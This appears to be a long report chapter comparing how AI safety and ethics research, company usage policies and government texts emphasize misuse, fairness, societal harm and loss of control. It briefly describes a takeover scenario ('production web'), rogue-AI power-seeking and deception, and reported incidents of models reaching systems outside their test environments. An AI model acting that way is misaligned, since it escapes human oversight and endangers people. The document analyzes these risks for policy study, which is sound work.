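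Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout and ended at 6.0%, so safety overtook ethics without reducing its share much. But the ethics share fell at the technical conferences, where safety researchers publish 97% of their papers.

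The largest group of ethics papers, 42%, concerned fairness and discrimination, and another 23% concerned privacy and surveillance. This fits the claim about fairness if "academics" means the ethics community. (Silva and Oduro did not record employers, so some of these papers come from companies.)

The papers support the claim about societal harm much less strongly. Of the ethics papers, 187 cover misinformation and public discourse, 58 cover labor and data work, and 33 cover environmental and societal impact, for a total of 278, or 6.6%. This is a low estimate because some papers on governance or surveillance also deal with societal harm, but fairness is clearly the bigger subject.

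Ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups far more often than safety papers did (78% versus 11%). A paper counted if even one sentence in its abstract mentioned such harm. Safety researchers tended to describe what a model does, with words such as "attacks" and "jailbreak", while ethics researchers tended to describe who is affected, with words such as "groups" and "bias".

### What the definitions build in

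Two of the coding rules guarantee part of this gap.

One is how the classes are defined. Ethics papers are defined as being about harm to people, and Silva and Oduro also put work on social bias in language models under ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. If researchers at a safety organization found that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, their paper would normally count as ethics, even if they called themselves safety researchers.

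The other is the definition of harm, which excludes catastrophic risk alone and general references to harmful content. An abstract that warns of human extinction and mentions no other harm is therefore recorded as not mentioning harm to people. This is a strange way to measure whether safety researchers care about people, but it suits Silva and Oduro's question of whether safety research, as the leading developers define it, has any place for harm to Black communities. They argue that it does not, and that the developers' definition is part of the problem.

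To check the labels, the researchers had a second language model repeat the coding on a sample. Its labels for whether the abstract mentioned harm to people matched the first model's on 85% of papers. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the two researchers then reviewed the 32 disagreements and chose the original label in 25. These checks show that the models applied the rules fairly consistently, but not whether the rules were good, because both models had the same instructions.

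Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, for the 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They put most of the remaining safety papers in separate classes for reliability and general machine learning. This suggests that the definition of safety research depends heavily on who classifies the papers, whereas the definition of ethics research is fairly settled.

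Silva and Oduro also used three measures that, they say, do not depend on the class labels. All three concern race:

- Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.
- Of the 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.
- Three ethics conferences published 55% of those 254 papers, although they published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

The count of eight depends on the labels, since the rule on social bias would have moved most papers about racial bias out of the safety class. The other two are better evidence. Some of the race-focused papers study harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that harm speakers of African American English, but still present it as an ethics problem.

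Subject matter explains a little more of the gap. About a third of the safety papers are on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and only 2% of those mention harm to people. Excluding the interpretability papers raises the share of safety papers that mention harm to people from 11% to about 16%. The share is 22% for papers on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and 46% for papers on auditing by outsiders. These figures are all well below 78%, so some real difference between the communities probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

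### How few safety papers concern catastrophe

Silva and Oduro found only 28 of 2,182 papers (1.3%) in the four subdomains they associate with catastrophic risk, fewer than would be expected if safety researchers stressed loss of control.

| Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 2 |
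| Biological risk | 1 |

Even this overstates the amount of work on loss of control, because biological risk and many tests for dangerous capabilities are also about misuse. Only 16 papers, or 0.7%, are about scheming or control.

A broader count would include three more research areas. Scalable oversight (113 papers) is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Agent foundations (37) is the theory of how goal-seeking systems behave, and "model organisms" (3) are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Adding these brings the total to 169 papers, or 7.7%. This may be too high, because some of the oversight papers are probably about improving today's chatbots.

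The 398 papers on alignment training are the hardest group to classify. Training a model to behave as its developers want could help prevent loss of control, but it can equally mean teaching the model to refuse requests from criminals.

By comparison, red-teaming, defenses against attacks and other safeguards account for 673 papers, or 31%. Much of this work deals with users who try to make a model do something forbidden. Safety researchers therefore seem to publish more at these conferences on problems close to misuse than on loss of control.

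The 1.3% is hard to take at face value because Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main subdomain and chose it from the title and abstract. A paper on a model's internal workings counts as interpretability, even if the researcher hopes the work will one day help catch deception. The figure therefore measures what researchers worked on and gives little information about their motives.

The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest research often appears in preprints and blogs. For their 2026 comparison, they gathered 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers largely from 35 laboratories and other organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They found that the safety research in this collection was mainly about anticipating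 the risks of capable systems. Loss of control may well be more prominent in these papers than at the big conferences.

### A broader safety literature

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same two researchers, suggests the opposite. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383, and sorted them into eight types of risk.

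The largest type was noise and outliers. A typical paper might be about how to stop an image classifier from failing when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest type was undesirable behavior, which includes theoretical work on AI systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and a few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that "only a very small fraction" of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

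Loss of control covers more than extinction, however. The review put misalignment between an AI system's goals and human preferences under a different heading, "lack of control enforcement", the fourth largest of the eight. Loss of control is therefore split between the smallest category and a mid-sized one, and it makes up more of this literature than the remark about extinction suggests.

The breadth is partly due to the search terms. "Robust" is common in machine learning and statistics, so it brings in papers by people who may never have considered themselves safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that gave no clear need for safe AI as a motivation, which removed some of these but probably not all.

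Whether the review counts against the claim depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. If everyone who wrote the 383 papers qualifies, most safety researchers do not stress loss of control. If only people worried about advanced AI qualify, the claim stands, but it is again nearly true by definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh prefer the broad definition. They argue that the narrow one excludes engineers who work on present-day failures and makes the public think that safety is only about doomsday.

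Silva and Oduro used a deliberately narrow definition of safety, built around advanced AI, and still found few papers on catastrophe. A broader definition would have added reliability papers and made the share of papers on catastrophe even lower. The definition of safety therefore can't explain why the share is so small.

The two studies also cover different periods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ended their search on November 1, 2023, just before safety's sharpest growth at the conferences. In Silva and Oduro's data, that growth brought more research on attacking and constraining language models. Agent foundations, meanwhile, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to under 1% in 2025. (The 2020 figure represents only six papers.)

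### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship at twelve conferences to test whether members of two communities with different priorities work mostly apart. Most collaborations stayed within one community, though about half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a handful of individuals. Most of this dependence, however, is a feature of the co-authorship network as a whole and would exist without any divide between the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 53%. For the best-connected 5%, it was 88% with the real labels and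 86% with shuffled ones.

They also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of up to five co-authorships could connect:

| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| A safety researcher and an ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels were random, about 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be connected, so there is some separation. Yet an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The safety community is fairly close-knit, while ethics researchers are spread out, perhaps because they come from many disciplines. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same community is no longer statistically significant.

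An author's research community is a loose guide to which risks a framework will emphasize, because many researchers who have published on safety have also published on ethics and may bring both sets of concerns to it.

### Loss of control in two frameworks

Risk frameworks are better evidence of what researchers fear than research papers, which mostly show what they are working on. Two of the best-known frameworks from safety researchers cover loss of control at length, along with other risks.

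Critch and Russell sort harms by who is accountable, so they have no separate category for loss of control. Two of their six types cover misuse, one by criminals and one by states. Three others cover AI that has a bigger effect than its creators expected, AI that has a worse effect than they expected, and companies that knowingly allow harm for profit or influence.

One of their stories shows how an AI system can cause large-scale harm that no one intended. An email assistant suggests replies and learns from which ones users accept. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about offending people, so it learns to make them nervous. Over several years, much of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The company that made the assistant takes years to notice.

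Loss of control is clearest in the remaining type, where no single group is responsible. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about a "production web":

1. Companies adopt AI tools that automate management, and later almost every other job.
2. Fully automated companies work faster and more cheaply, so companies that keep human staff fall behind.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade with one another until they can run without any human input.
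4. Their goals, which they learned by imitating business leaders, turn out not to include keeping people alive and well.
5. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot easily stop them.

In the worst version, the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. People lose control through ordinary competition, without any machine rebelling or anyone misusing the technology, so the story is as much about societal harm as about misaligned AI. Critch and Russell wrote it partly to correct their own field. Most earlier papers on extinction and other society-wide risks had concentrated on a single advanced system with the wrong goals, which the two thought left out too much.

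How much Critch and Russell's paper emphasizes misuse depends on whether one counts its risk types or its stories. Misuse makes up a third of the risk types, but none of the seven fictional stories is about weaponization. Critch and Russell left out a story about criminals because they thought readers could easily imagine one.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories. All three researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the framework is about safety and also comes from a safety organization.

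| Category | Examples | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Engineered pandemics, propaganda, mass surveillance | 7 |
| AI race | Automated warfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI | 12 |
| Organizational risks | Accidents, leaked or stolen models, poor safety culture | 9 |
| Rogue AIs | Flawed goals, power-seeking, deception | 9 |

The last of the four categories is loss of control in the usual sense, and it takes up about a quarter of the pages. Malicious use comes first, and the AI race gets the most space.

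A looser count would give loss of control a larger share of the pages. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that competition could push companies and armies to hand decisions over to AI, which is a gradual form of losing control. Adding the whole race section would raise the share to 57%, although that section also covers unemployment and war. Their discussion of malicious use also includes people who deliberately release AI agents that no one controls.

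None of the four categories is about fairness, partly because the overview is limited to catastrophes. Critch and Russell set their threshold at harm to society and include widespread harm to individuals and groups. Their first story is about an algorithm that keeps people who resemble past offenders out of work. One framework can therefore cover fairness while another from the same community leaves it out, depending on how severe a harm must be to be included.

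Both frameworks give loss of control much more room than the conference papers do. It takes up at least a quarter of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, compared with between 1% and 8% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Someone who knew the safety community only through its frameworks would greatly overestimate how much of its published research is about AI escaping human control, though the conference papers alone might not show that this is a central worry.

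## Government documents and how they differ from company policies

The claim that authors shape AI risk frameworks does not imply which risks governments will emphasize. The ethics principles that public bodies issued from 2016 to 2019 differed from others mainly in paying more attention to jobs and economic growth. Governments have since written laws, standards and testing agreements, which researchers have compared with the rules companies set for their customers and themselves.

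### What usage policies are for

A usage policy is part of the contract between an AI company and its customers. The company can train its model to refuse some requests, but it can't foresee everything a customer might try. A list of forbidden uses gives the company grounds to close an account and helps it argue that any harm was the customer's fault. The terms of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, state that users bear all the risks of using the service.

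Companies that let people download a model often put similar rules in its license. These rules are harder to enforce because people can run the model on their own computers, where the company can't monitor its use.

Because the rules in a usage policy bind only customers, even fairness harm looks like misuse. A ban on using a chatbot to harass a religious minority is a rule against discrimination, but it is aimed at customers who mean to discriminate. It doesn't protect a job applicant whom the model ranks lower because of her name when nobody intended that. Google's policy is broader and covers content that may have unfair effects on people. Loss of control is even harder to address in a usage policy, since a company can hardly forbid its customers to let the model develop goals of its own.

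### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of usage policies with government rules. It compares 16 policies from nine developers, grouped into 13 sets, with eight government documents: two EU laws, five Chinese regulations and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

The researchers read every line, extracted each risk, and merged risks that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, while Google banned unlicensed work in those fields and in accounting. They put both rules under "advice in heavily regulated industries", with accounting as a narrower risk that only Google named. They did this by hand because they worried that a language model would produce false information.

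The result is a hierarchy with four groups at the top, 45 categories at the third level and 314 specific risks at the bottom.

| Group | Categories | Specific risks |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 8 | 145 |

The number of specific risks in a group is a poor guide to emphasis. Discrimination has 60 risks because the researchers combined every type of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age. They treated privacy the same way and got 72. Those two subjects make up 42% of the 314 risks largely because of how the researchers counted. The 45 categories are a better basis for comparison.

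Only three of the 45 categories appear in every set of company policies and in the rules of all three governments: privacy violations, sensitive data and a general category for other crimes.

| Category | Company policies (13 sets) | Governments (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 13 | Not all |
| Child sexual abuse material | 12 | Not all |
| Unsafe autonomous operation | 6 | 3 |
| Unfair market practices | 2 | 3 |
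| Disrupting social order | 2 | 1 (China) |
| Harm to workers | 0 | 1 (United States) |

Companies focus most on the text and images their models might produce. The researchers note that government rules are often less detailed here, for example on the promotion of self-harm. Governments focus more on markets and on AI that operates without a human in charge. The last category is the closest in the scheme to loss of control, but it mainly concerns customers who connect a model to machinery or other systems without supervision, so it reveals little about whether either side worries about misaligned AI.

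All three governments cover discriminatory activities, while at least one set of company policies does not. This is slight evidence that governments stress fairness more than companies do.

Biden's order warned against AI that worsens jobs, undermines workers' rights, subjects staff to undue surveillance or causes harmful disruption to the labor force. No company's policy covered any of these harms. Part of the reason is that a usage policy can't prevent mass unemployment. But it could forbid employers to use a model to spy on their staff, and none did. Companies that sell automation to employers also have a commercial reason not to raise the subject.

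### Breadth and legal force

The EU's and China's rules each mention 23 of the 45 categories. The paper gives two different counts for the American order, 20 and 16. By contrast, the policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each cover at least 32, or more than 70%.

AIR 2024 presents government regulation as narrower than people commonly claim, and suggests that governments could require more without burdening some companies. The selection of documents favors this result. The researchers left out company policies that they found too general, including those of Microsoft and Amazon, so the paper compares government documents only with the more detailed company policies. Adding a forbidden use to a contract is also easier than adding a risk to a law, because a government has to define the risk, enforce the law and defend it in court.

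The EU appears to emphasize a much wider range of risks when the count includes text that has no legal force. Its 23 categories include risks that appear only in recitals, which impose no duties. Counting only the risks for which the AI Act imposes mandatory requirements leaves 7 categories.

Laws can also shape company policies. DeepSeek and Baidu, the only two developers in the study that say they serve mainland China, cover more than 90% of the categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Both forbid content that disrupts social order, which no Western company in the study mentions. The researchers point out that some of these bans, such as the one on "subverting state power", amount to censorship. The bans probably reflect Chinese law rather than the companies' own view of AI risk.

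A single company's policies also change over time. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses and added more detail on political manipulation and election interference.

### Differences between governments

The EU, American and Chinese rules have few categories in common. The paper counts seven shared categories but names ten, and even ten would be less than half of the EU's or China's list. Only the EU addresses AI that exploits people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty, and only China requires ethical review of systems that can mobilize public opinion.

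Four later official texts differ at least as much.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI in July 2024 to accompany its voluntary guide to managing AI risk. The profile lists 12 risks, including help with weapons, harmful bias, false information and environmental damage. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published that September, separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its use. It covers crime, discrimination, disruption of the traditional social order, and future AI that seeks power over people.

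The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks in every case: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned, has sections on eight risks, from cyberattacks to effects on the labor market.

In this table, "yes" means that a text gives the risk a heading or category of its own.

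| | NIST profile | China's framework | EU code | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Societal harm | Yes | Yes | Manipulation only | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Misuse is the only one of the four risks that all these texts cover, so its inclusion doesn't distinguish company policies from government documents. Knowing that officials wrote or commissioned a text isn't enough to predict how it covers fairness or loss of control.

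Scope probably explains much of the split on fairness. The EU code's four risks apply only to the most advanced models, while the NIST profile covers generative AI in general. EU texts are inconsistent on this, however, since Recital 110 of the AI Act includes harmful bias among the risks of these same models. Companies that follow the code also have to look for further risks, including to fundamental rights, so they could still assess bias. Date may also matter, because the two texts with a heading for fairness are from 2024 and the two without one are newer.

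Governments can also leave out their own conduct. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, compares 12 political risks of AI, including an AI arms race, with the EU's AI Act and criticizes the Act's exemption for systems designed exclusively for military purposes. The exemption is convenient for governments that buy weapons, but it also has a legal reason, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

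### British guidance and Anthropic's scaling policy

A fairer comparison would match company documents with government documents that have the same purpose. Britain made this possible before its AI safety summit in November 2023 by publishing guidance on how developers should manage the risks of increasingly capable models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that Britain also asked several companies to set out their policies in nine areas.

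*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compares part of this guidance with the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The guidance recommended 27 practices for scaling. Four researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, each picked the six they thought essential for reducing catastrophic risk. They kept the practices that at least two of them had picked and combined two similar ones, which left seven.

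| British recommendation | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Tests current abilities and forecasts future ones |
| Monitor during development and after release | Frequent tests in training, but only automated detection after release |
| Define usable risk thresholds | Thresholds too vague to verify |
| Proceed only with safeguards in place | Yes |
| Tell the government when a model crosses a threshold | Only in one kind of extreme emergency |
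| Prepare to pause | Yes |
| Let outsiders verify compliance | Outside checks of test results start too late |

Anthropic's policy was narrower on informing the government. It mentioned contacting authorities only for a case such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only to consult them about loosening Anthropic's own restrictions.

The criticism of the thresholds is more technical. Anthropic had four safety levels, and its provisional threshold for the top one was that AI had become the main source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI must at least equal the risk from everything else. They cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year. The most lenient limit they found in other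 industries for accidents of that size was 0.01% a year. The threshold would therefore allow at least

$$\frac{0.01}{0.0001} = 100$$

times as much risk before the strictest safeguards applied. It would also move with the baseline. If the danger from ordinary biotechnology rose to 10% a year, the danger from AI could rise to 10% as well.

The 0.01% limit, however, is the researchers' standard. In its guidance, the British government asked companies to define thresholds but did not specify how much risk was acceptable, so this part of the comparison shows Anthropic's gap with other industries more than its gap with the government.

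The gaps in the table concern what a company promises to do and to whom it must answer, not which risks it considers. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic was right to leave bias out, because bias is not purely a product of scaling. They chose which practices to compare by their effect on catastrophic risk, so the comparison can't show whether the British government cared more about fairness than Anthropic did.

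Other companies would probably have done worse. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* scored companies' replies to the British government's request against the guidance and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called most of the government's requests fine but criticized the lack of independent risk assessments. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the comparison describes the situation in 2023.

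### A thousand laws and policies

The MIT team behind the AI Risk Repository has also mapped laws and policies with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) began with more than 950 documents from the AGORA database. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the whole collection against the repository's categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from the database as of March 23, 2026.

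| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from interacting AI systems |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The second entry on the left is unreliable. An earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for that result to be usable. The model also tends to overrate documents that contain governance language, as almost every law does.

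Discrimination, weapons and AI pursuing its own goals are in neither column, so the ranking provides little information about three of the four kinds of risk in the claim. The top entry covers attacks on AI systems, not the use of AI to attack others. Three of the five least covered risks are societal. This need not conflict with public bodies' attention to employment in their ethics principles, because the repository has a separate category for inequality and worse jobs, which is also in neither column.

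Lawmakers neglect AI welfare and the risks from interacting AI systems. Nearly all the frameworks in the repository cover these risks poorly or not at all, so switching from a company's framework to a government's would not help a reader find them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that most of the documents in the map are American government proposals, the majority of them federal. The results are therefore better evidence of what American lawmakers and officials want to regulate than of what governments in general have regulated.

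Mentioning a risk in a law doesn't always lead to action. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 prominent government and company documents on each of eight groups of risks. In 58% of cases the document did not address the risks, and in another 30% it only mentioned them. Just 2% of cases combined substantive rules with enforcement. These are one person's scores, but they are in line with the drop from 23 risk categories to 7 when AIR 2024 counted only the EU's binding rules.

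### How politics changes the list

A government can change which risks it prioritizes while keeping the same institution. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The two governments came from opposite sides of politics, so party alone doesn't explain the move away from fairness.

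The American change was part of a wider shift. Biden's 2023 order promised safeguards against "unintended bias, discrimination, infringements on privacy" and other harms (GovInfo). President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). In July 2025 his administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. Three of the 12 risks in the NIST profile (false information, environmental damage and harmful bias) are closely related to those subjects.

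The clearest evidence comes from two sets of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, one under President Biden in July 2023 and one under President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the first set, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the second.

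| Risk | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical threats | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Models that copy themselves | Misalignment and unintended hacking |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Harm to children | Yes | No |

Three of the eight commitments in 2023 mentioned bias, but the 2026 accord doesn't. Sector and document type can't explain the difference, because four of the companies are the same and both texts are voluntary promises about advanced models. The change of president is the most likely reason, especially since the accord names the same three threats that the administration assigned to its renamed institute in 2025.

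Factors other than politics could also explain the accord's choice of threats. The accord is far shorter, at about a page, and introduces its three threats as examples. Recent events also shaped it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the passage on unintended hacking with incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside their test environments, so a different president might well have asked for the same passage.

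The accord also calls for stricter oversight than the earlier commitments did. An internal team would check each company's controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the whole process. The 2023 text included external testing of models but no such system of audits. The accord therefore promises stronger oversight, at least on paper, but covers a narrower list of risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

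European priorities are also changing. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products. They also agreed to ban the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, according to Prakash Jaganathan's *Daily Briefing* (2026), which summarizes a note by the law firm White & Case. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the delay postpones some of the Act's main protections against unfair treatment. Only one company in AIR 2024, Stability AI, had named the newly banned use in its policy.

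Some official priorities are not public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation now reviews models before release for cybersecurity risks, national security risks and misuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In August 2026, the White House and leading developers met over a voluntary framework for these reviews, which the government did not publish, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework in a letter dated September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The companies' safety frameworks were public at that point, while the government was using one that outsiders could not read.

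## Why authors emphasize different risks

At least six factors may explain why authors emphasize different risks. Authors may list the risks they feel responsible for, or the ones that suit their interests. Their training, data or funders may lead them to focus on certain subjects. A document's purpose may also determine most of its contents.

The two studies that compare sectors most directly both suggest causes, but neither can establish them. Schiff and colleagues scored existing documents and Strauss and colleagues counted published papers, so neither study could separate the effects of authors' employers, training, funding and readers, which all differed at once. Schiff and colleagues write that they cannot definitively show why some topics got so little attention, and suggest interviewing the people who wrote the documents. Strauss and colleagues write more confidently that commercial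 incentives and "x-risk" ideology (a focus on existential risk) shape research priorities, but their counts are also consistent with most of the other explanations.

### Responsibility

Schiff and colleagues suggest that authors write about what they see as their job, which could explain why they emphasize different risks even if none of them is hiding anything. Governments are responsible for the national economy, so they discuss employment. Companies answer to customers and shareholders, so they discuss product flaws they can fix. NGOs often see themselves as watchdogs, so they discuss accountability.

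The priorities in each sector's ethics principles closely match its traditional role, which is the best evidence for why authors emphasize different risks. Some companies also raised unemployment, but Schiff and colleagues think they may have seen it as a problem for public institutions to solve.

Governments neglected, to some extent, risks that were plainly their responsibility, which counts against this explanation. They are responsible for human rights and for limiting inequality, but their documents gave these subjects no extra attention to match their interest in growth. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies often treated inequality as an unfortunate side effect of innovation, to be eased by retraining workers.

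Authors also decide for themselves which risks are their responsibility. A company that treats unemployment as the government's responsibility may be right, or it may be avoiding an expensive duty.

### Commercial and political interest

Authors may play down risks that could lose them money, votes or freedom to act. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records of AI in use can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits. The best evidence that governments play down risks is that the White House dropped bias from its voluntary commitments after a change of president.

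Self-interest could also explain an emphasis on misuse. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes how industries shift blame from a product's design to its users. Fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, and gun lobbies emphasized mental health over access to guns. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarization. A framework that stresses misuse similarly attributes the danger to customers' actions, though misuse is still a real danger.

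Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for this pattern in 295 papers from leading journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers revealed such a tie anywhere in the text. Ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics.

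Ties were about as common as expected in the other three areas: mental health, political behavior and social network analysis. This is a problem for the explanation, because social media companies have a lot to lose from research on mental health. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors also acknowledge they have not shown that money redirected anyone's attention. Researchers who run experiments on users may just need more help from the companies.

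Companies sometimes emphasize risks even when doing so could hurt them, which is evidence against the explanation that authors choose risks out of self-interest. Companies published proportionally more papers than universities on the accuracy of language models, and OpenAI's promise to halt development at its most serious danger level could be expensive. Self-interest could still explain dire warnings, because they advertise how powerful the product is. But if self-interest can explain both emphasizing a risk and omitting it, no document could count against the explanation. In a fair test, researchers would record which risks would most harm an author's interests before reading what the author wrote.

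### Training and methods

People tend to notice the problems their training equips them to solve. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of a workshop that Google researchers organized on training AI without pooling users' data. It dealt more with protecting data from attackers than with privacy as a human right.

Either the company's interests or the authors' training could explain this example, because a technical fix is often the cheapest option for a company. Either could also explain Schiff and colleagues' finding that companies favored problems with apparent technical fixes.

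Somewhat better evidence suggests that the research methods available to authors affect which risks they emphasize. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, reports that companies and nonprofits often lack formal ethics review, which makes it hard for them to run studies on people, especially risky ones. A policy manager at one nonprofit funds student fellowships at universities for this reason. Research on how AI affects people could therefore be concentrated in universities even if companies cared about it just as much.

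The papers that Strauss and colleagues collected are some evidence against training as the main reason authors emphasize different risks. University researchers published far more on misinformation, relative to their total output, than company researchers did. Yet the two groups probably share much of their training, since Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move back and forth between universities and company laboratories.

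### Access to data

Researchers can only study what they can observe. Companies have records of what users ask their models, safety incident reports, the data used to adjust the models and internal test results. Outsiders have to rely on published incidents, limited collections of chats and tests of public models.

Data access could explain why company researchers do so much work on testing and alignment, since they can examine models before release. But companies also have by far the best data on risks that arise once people are using AI, so they would be expected to publish the most about those risks. Yet on most of these subjects, companies publish less than universities do. Data access can explain this only in combination with another factor, such as a reluctance to publish bad news.

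Giving outside researchers a company's usage records would be a good test of the data explanation. If lack of data has held them back, they should soon write more about AI in use. If they don't, the cause is probably something else.

### Company funding

Companies can also influence researchers they don't employ. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' support for AI ethics with the tobacco industry's support for health research. In 1954, as the public was learning of the link between smoking and lung cancer, tobacco companies published an advertisement promising to cooperate with health experts. They later gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of their research council's money funded work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some funded projects on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

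To see how widespread funding from technology companies is, the two researchers searched the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table covers only professors who gave enough information.

| Professors | Had direct company funding | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
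| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
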